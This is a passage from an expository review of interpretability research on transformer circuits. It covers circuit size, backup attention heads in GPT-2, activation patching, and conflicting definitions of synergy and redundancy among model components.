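The count of 26 depends partly on a threshold. Wang's team counted a head as a backup if its direct effect on the answer exceeded 2% once the name movers were disabled (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026, *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*). Only four of the eight backups behave much like name movers.

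Researchers who use automatic methods often choose the circuit's size themselves. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) scored every attention head and MLP block in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. In their main comparison, they kept the top 10% for each input, which was 23 to 119 components, depending on the model. When they scored individual MLP neurons instead, the top 10% was 23,000 to 35,000 neurons.

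They then defined a task's circuit as the components that appeared for at least half of 1,000 examples. With one scoring method, a median of 89% of an example's heads and MLP blocks belonged to the task's circuit, compared with 4% of its neurons. But the circuits of heads and MLP blocks were hardly specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. For neuron circuits, the difference was 29.4 points. In one Llama model, the circuits for all six tasks, from addition to science questions, shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP blocks.

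A second scoring method gave similar contrasts but selected different components. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared only 23% of their combined heads and MLP blocks, while the first method's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. A circuit's size and components therefore depend heavily on how researchers look for it.

Circuits can also be much larger when the units are learned features. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) describes switching off each of the 4,065 active features in one layer of Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. This produced almost 1.4 million significant effects on features in three later layers, with each feature affecting 343 others on average.

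### Circuits with very few connections

Another approach is to train networks that have to use small circuits. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task with everything else fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

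The circuit that closes a string with the matching quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections. A node is a single neuron or channel through which a layer reads or writes. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another responds positively to a double mark and negatively to a single one. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's signal, which determines the closing mark.

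Suppose all 12 nodes are essential, so the score is 1 when they all work and 0 when any of them fails. Then the only nonzero dividend is the 12-way effect. Yet every step is easy to follow, and the most complicated one combines the position the head attends to with what it copies from there. The high order would come from a chain of small steps, as with the fifty molecules.

Understanding a circuit also helped Gao and colleagues predict a failure. One model determines how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. A longer list should dilute this average and cause the model to close a nested list as if it were not nested. Longer lists did cause this error, both in that model and in ordinary models of similar ability.

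Making the weights sparser also makes a model worse at predicting code. Larger models reduce this trade-off, but the researchers hadn't scaled beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping the circuits simple. They say sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and are unlikely ever to match the leading models. They also examined only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. The results show that a transformer can do some simple tasks with small, readable circuits, but they don't show that ordinary models use such circuits.

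### When other heads take over

Researchers can measure how components act jointly by applying the dividend formula to the drop in the model's score when components are removed. The joint effect of a pair is the drop from removing both minus the sum of the drops from removing each alone. Because the calculation starts from the intact model, these effects are the same as OR interactions, with components in place of words.

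In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) used this formula to study the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Their score was the margin between the logits for "Mary" and "John", which averaged 2.57 in the intact model. They removed a head by setting its output to zero.

| Heads removed | Sum of separate costs | Actual cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
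| all 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The name movers appear almost unnecessary if one removes only them, and so do the backups. Removing both groups costs nearly twice as much as the separate effects predict. Treating each group as a single unit gives margins of 2.57 with both groups, 2.29 with only the backups, 2.27 with only the name movers and 1.27 with neither. The joint effect is:

2.57 − 2.29 − 2.27 + 1.27 = −0.72

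This is a redundancy. The backups are worth 0.30 when the name movers work and 1.02 when they don't.

The calculation doesn't show how many individual heads act jointly, because the 0.72 is the sum of the effects of 1,785 groups of heads. These range from pairs to all eleven heads, and each includes at least one name mover and at least one backup. A person can still understand the main point, that the backups take over if the name movers fail, by treating the name movers as one chunk and the backups as another. That description would not be enough to predict what happens if, say, one name mover and five backups fail.

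Gong and colleagues also provide some indirect evidence about interaction order. Their method, CoAx, measures the effect of removing each of the other 141 heads, first in the intact model and then with the three name movers removed. The change in a head's effect is the sum of all its interactions with the name movers, from pairs up to the four-way interaction with all three. CoAx then ranks the heads by how much their effects grew.

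CoAx ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time. With only pairwise interactions, the figure was 92.7%, so three- and four-way effects added little to finding the backups. Those effects could still be large, because a ranking can stay nearly the same even if its scores change a lot. The best of four standard methods that score each head separately in the intact model reached 66.5%. Such methods can't distinguish a backup that does nothing until another head fails from a head that never does anything. But ranking heads by how closely their activity in the intact model tracked that of the name movers reached 93%, almost as high as CoAx.

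The result was specific to the name movers. The researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for ones whose removal disrupted the model about as much as removing the name movers. Removing these sets didn't reveal the backups, which ranked above other heads only about 40% of the time.

Heads other than the eight backups also compensate. Gong and colleagues measured how strongly each head directly pushes the output towards "Mary" and away from "John". When they removed the name movers, the backups' total contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68, while that of the other 133 heads rose slightly more, from −0.77 to 0.39. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found one likely reason, a negative name mover that normally reduces the margin by 1.25 but increased it by 0.27 once the name movers were disabled.

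Evidence from other models is weaker. Gong and colleagues compared CoAx scores with a direct measure of compensation. After removing the main heads, they prevented another head from changing its output in response and measured how much the model's score fell. Across four kinds of mechanism in GPT-2 small, the average rank correlation between the two measures was only 0.12. In eight other models with up to 8 billion parameters, they removed the four main heads for continuing repeated text along with ten others. Removing the ten that CoAx chose always had a larger effect than removing random ones. But one standard method that used only the intact model did about as well on average, so the test doesn't show that the chosen heads were backups.

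### The interaction inside activation patching

Activation patching can measure joint effects even when researchers patch only one component. It compares a clean prompt with a corrupted one. Researchers can corrupt an attention head's output during the clean run and measure how much the score falls, or restore its clean output during the corrupted run and measure how much the score rises.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the difference between the two results is exactly an interaction between the head and the rest of the model. If Y is the score, with the state of the head written first and the state of everything else second, then:

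fall from corrupting = Y(clean, clean) − Y(corrupted, clean)

rise from restoring = Y(clean, corrupted) − Y(corrupted, corrupted)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the usual four-value calculation:

INT = Y(clean, clean) − Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted) + Y(corrupted, corrupted)

The researchers tested all the heads in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, where the corrupted prompts didn't repeat any name. Restoring one name mover raised the score by 2.575, more than restoring any other head did, but corrupting it lowered the score by only 0.294, the twelfth-largest drop. The interaction term was −2.281. In a clean run, other heads can make up for most of what this name mover does.

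The nine heads that help detect the repeated name showed the opposite pattern. Corrupting them did enough damage to rank all nine among the top 26 heads. Restoring any one of them had almost no effect, because its signal is of little use when the rest of the model is processing a prompt without a repeated name. Patching in only one direction would therefore miss either some backups or many of the heads that the name movers rely on.

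### Why the interaction depends on the prompts

The size of the interaction term depends on curvature, meaning how far the relationship between a component's output and the final score departs from a straight line. Suppose a head adds m to a single number z inside the network, the rest of the model adds r, and later layers turn the result into a score f. Then:

INT = f(z + m + r) − f(z + m) − f(z + r) + f(z)

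If f is a straight line, INT is zero. If f(z) = z², INT is 2mr, so it grows with both changes. For a real network, where m and r are long lists of numbers, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that:

|INT| ≤ size of m × size of r × greatest curvature

The greatest curvature is the maximum over the region between the four hidden states in the calculation.

Similar prompts therefore tend to make interactions look small. In one grammar test, where the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the rankings of heads from corrupting and restoring had a correlation of 0.996. In the task with Mary and John, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it removed the repetition. In the larger GPT-2 medium, the correlation for prompts without the repetition was 0.15. The same heads in the same network can seem nearly additive or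 highly interactive, depending on the comparison prompt.

Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on transformers compiled from short programs, because they know the correct circuit in advance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction in 99 of 129 such transformers. A method that works well on these could still fail on a trained model.

INT treats the rest of the model as a single element, so it doesn't show how many heads act jointly. A value of −2.281 could come from interactions with one other head or from a joint effect of twenty heads.

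Groups of heads also interact. Corrupting the 26 heads in the circuit lowered the margin by 4.75, and corrupting the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. Corrupting all 144 lowered it by 3.68, less than corrupting the circuit alone. The heads outside the circuit help when the circuit is intact but push towards the wrong name when it is corrupted. The circuit and the other heads therefore have a synergy of about 2.5 (4.75 + 1.44 − 3.68), even though the name movers and backups within the circuit are redundant with each other.

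### Opposite uses of "synergy"

Reports of synergy and redundancy among components often seem to contradict each other, partly because researchers use the words differently. The table shows the effect of removing components in the two simplest cases.

| What the behaviour needs | Cost of removing A | Cost of removing B | Cost of removing both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A or B | 0 | 0 | 1 |

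If a task needs both components, removing both lowers performance by less than the sum of the drops from removing each alone. This is a synergy by the definition used for "never" and "fails". If either component is enough, removing both lowers performance by more than that sum. This is a redundancy, and Gong and colleagues use "redundant" in this way.

Kendiukhov uses "synergy" and "redundancy" in the opposite senses. He removed features from Geneformer in eight groups of three, most of which consisted of features linked to the same biological process, and measured 5,000 effects on later features. The combined effect was less than the sum of the separate effects in 94.1% of cases and greater in only seven (0.14%). He concludes that the model has massive redundancy and almost no synergy. Under the other definition, most of these effects would count as synergies and the seven exceptions as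 redundancies.

Both labels may describe the mechanism poorly. Three features could have a small combined effect because they form a chain, or because removing the first two already turns off the later feature, so removing the third can't reduce it further.

Kendiukhov also reports that redundancy "deepens" with order, because removing two features had 74% of the summed effect and removing three had only 59%. The pairwise effects alone can explain this. If each feature has an effect of 1, removing two has an effect of 2 × 0.74 = 1.48, which is 0.52 less than the sum. Subtracting 0.52 for each of the three pairs predicts an effect of 1.44 for all three features. The measured effect is 3 × 0.59 = 1.77, so the three-way term is about +0.33, which increases the combined effect.

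Whether an interaction has the same sign in the score as in the drops in score depends on the size of the group. For pairs, a synergy in the score gives a negative interaction in the drops. The signs agree for groups of three and are opposite again for groups of four.

Once the signs match, some of the findings agree even though the studies removed heads in different ways. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested all 36 pairs that combine an S-inhibition head with one of the nine heads that help detect repetition. In every pair, removing both heads reduced performance by less than the sum of the reductions from removing each alone, as expected if the S-inhibition heads rely on information from the others. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, also found strong synergy between S-inhibition heads and a head that helps detect repetition, although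 they replaced heads with average values instead of values from a corrupted prompt.

Aghilar and colleagues measured the joint effect of each pair of heads in all 256 combinations of eight other heads. They report the most positive effect as the pair's synergy and the most negative as its redundancy. A pair can therefore have both, and its average effect over all the combinations could still be close to zero. Pairs of name movers averaged 0.272 for synergy and 0.165 for redundancy. The researchers describe heads with the same role as mostly redundant, but their figures show more synergy than redundancy for both name movers and S-inhibition heads.

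### What replaces a removed component

The choice of what replaces a head's output can also change which components seem to interact. Gong and colleagues used zeros, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues used outputs from a corrupted prompt. With the corrupted outputs, three of the four backups that most resemble name movers didn't become more important when the name movers' outputs were replaced, and their interactions with the name movers were 0.02 or less. Another backup's effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31. A name mover with corrupted outputs still writes something, possibly a different name, so other heads may not respond as they would to an output of zero.

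Removing a head also affects unrelated heads, because layer normalisation rescales the rest of the hidden state when one contribution is taken away. When Gong and colleagues prevented this rescaling, the backup heads kept about 81% of their growth in importance, and CoAx distinguished them from other heads even better. Rescaling therefore added small interactions throughout the network but didn't create the backup effect.

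Butler and colleagues removed attention heads from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured its accuracy on history questions. In the last three layers, joint effects accounted for a larger share of the variation in accuracy than in the earlier layers they tested, especially joint effects between heads in the same layer.

Heads in the same layer work in parallel, so their outputs can interact only later, in an MLP, layer normalisation, a later attention head or the final score. For heads in the last few layers, few of these later steps remain. Measuring accuracy can also make a sum of small effects look like a joint effect, because accuracy changes only when an answer flips between right and wrong. Repeating the test with the logit of the right answer would show how much of the interaction between late heads comes from this threshold.

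### Synergy without ablation

Other studies measure how heads behave together without removing any of them. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) recorded the strength of each head's output while models generated 100 tokens. For each pair of heads, they estimated how much information about the pair's later activity was available only from both heads together (synergy) and how much was available from either one alone (redundancy).

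In Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, attention heads in the middle layers ranked highest for synergy relative to redundancy, and those in the early and late layers ranked lowest. The researchers call the middle layers a "synergistic core" and compare it to a similar pattern in the human brain. In Pythia-1B, the pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually. Removing heads from most to least synergistic changed the models' output more than removing them in random order.

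This is good evidence that the measure picks out important heads, but it doesn't show that they act jointly on the output. Testing that would require comparing the damage from removing several heads together with the sum of their separate effects. Each head's score is also the difference between its synergy rank and its redundancy rank, so some layers must score highest even if redundancy is greater than synergy everywhere.

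Butler and colleagues found more interaction in late layers, but this doesn't contradict the result above. The share of variation they measured includes both synergy and redundancy, so highly redundant late layers would also score highly.

Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, reports that groups of three heads are consistently redundant. He ran BERT, GPT-2 and a small Llama-style model on 500 maths problems and recorded which tokens each head attended to most. He then treated each head's whole sequence of choices as a single symbol and calculated its entropy, a measure of how varied the symbols are. If H is the entropy of a head or group of heads, the scores are:

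pair = H₁ + H₂ − H₁₂

triple = H₁₂ + H₁₃ + H₂₃ − H₁ − H₂ − H₃ − H₁₂₃

Every triple he tested had a negative score, which he interprets as redundancy. But the scores probably reflect the number of examples. Two problems will almost never produce the same long sequence of choices. If all 500 sequences are different, the entropy reaches its maximum of ln 500, or 6.215, for every head and every group of heads. Each pair then scores 6.215 and each triple scores −6.215, whatever the heads are doing. Nearly all the pairs in BERT's first layer did score 6.215.

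The same explanation fits GPT-2, where one head's sequences varied less and apparently had an entropy of about 5.4. If the other heads' sequences were all different, any triple containing that head would score about −5.4. Bouchaffra reports −5.403 for one such triple. The method would need far more examples or much shorter sequences to reveal anything about redundancy.

### How rarely anyone measures larger groups

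The table shows the largest groups whose joint effects each study reports separately. Some studies include larger groups only as part of a total.

| Study | Components | What happens to them | Largest group reported separately |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Butler and colleagues | Llama heads | set to zero | none, only totals |
| Gong and colleagues | GPT-2 heads | set to zero | 2 |
| Vaidyanathan and colleagues | GPT-2 heads | values from another prompt | 2 |
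| Aghilar and colleagues | GPT-2 heads | average values | 2 |
| Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues | heads in several models | observed only | 2 |
| Kendiukhov | Geneformer features | set to zero | 3 |
| Bouchaffra | heads in three models | observed only | 3 |

None of these studies reports the size of a four-way effect, so they can't show whether components often act jointly in groups larger than people can handle. Pairwise results can't show this either, because they may include the effects of larger groups without separating them out, as pairwise scores for words can.

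One reason for the gap is the amount of computation needed to test larger groups. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of attention heads, but about 17 million groups of four and 481 million groups of five. Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 heads, has about 46 billion groups of four. Researchers therefore have to choose a few components in advance or assume most effects are close to zero.

For a small set of heads, though, the necessary measurements already exist. Aghilar and colleagues ran GPT-2 small with all 1,024 combinations of ten heads from the circuit, which is enough to calculate all 210 four-way effects and all 252 five-way effects without running the model again. They could also test how well effects of order four or less reproduce the margin. If higher-order effects mattered, researchers would still have to trace the connections between the heads, as Gao and colleagues did for the string-closing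 circuit, to learn whether the heads combine in one step or form a chain.
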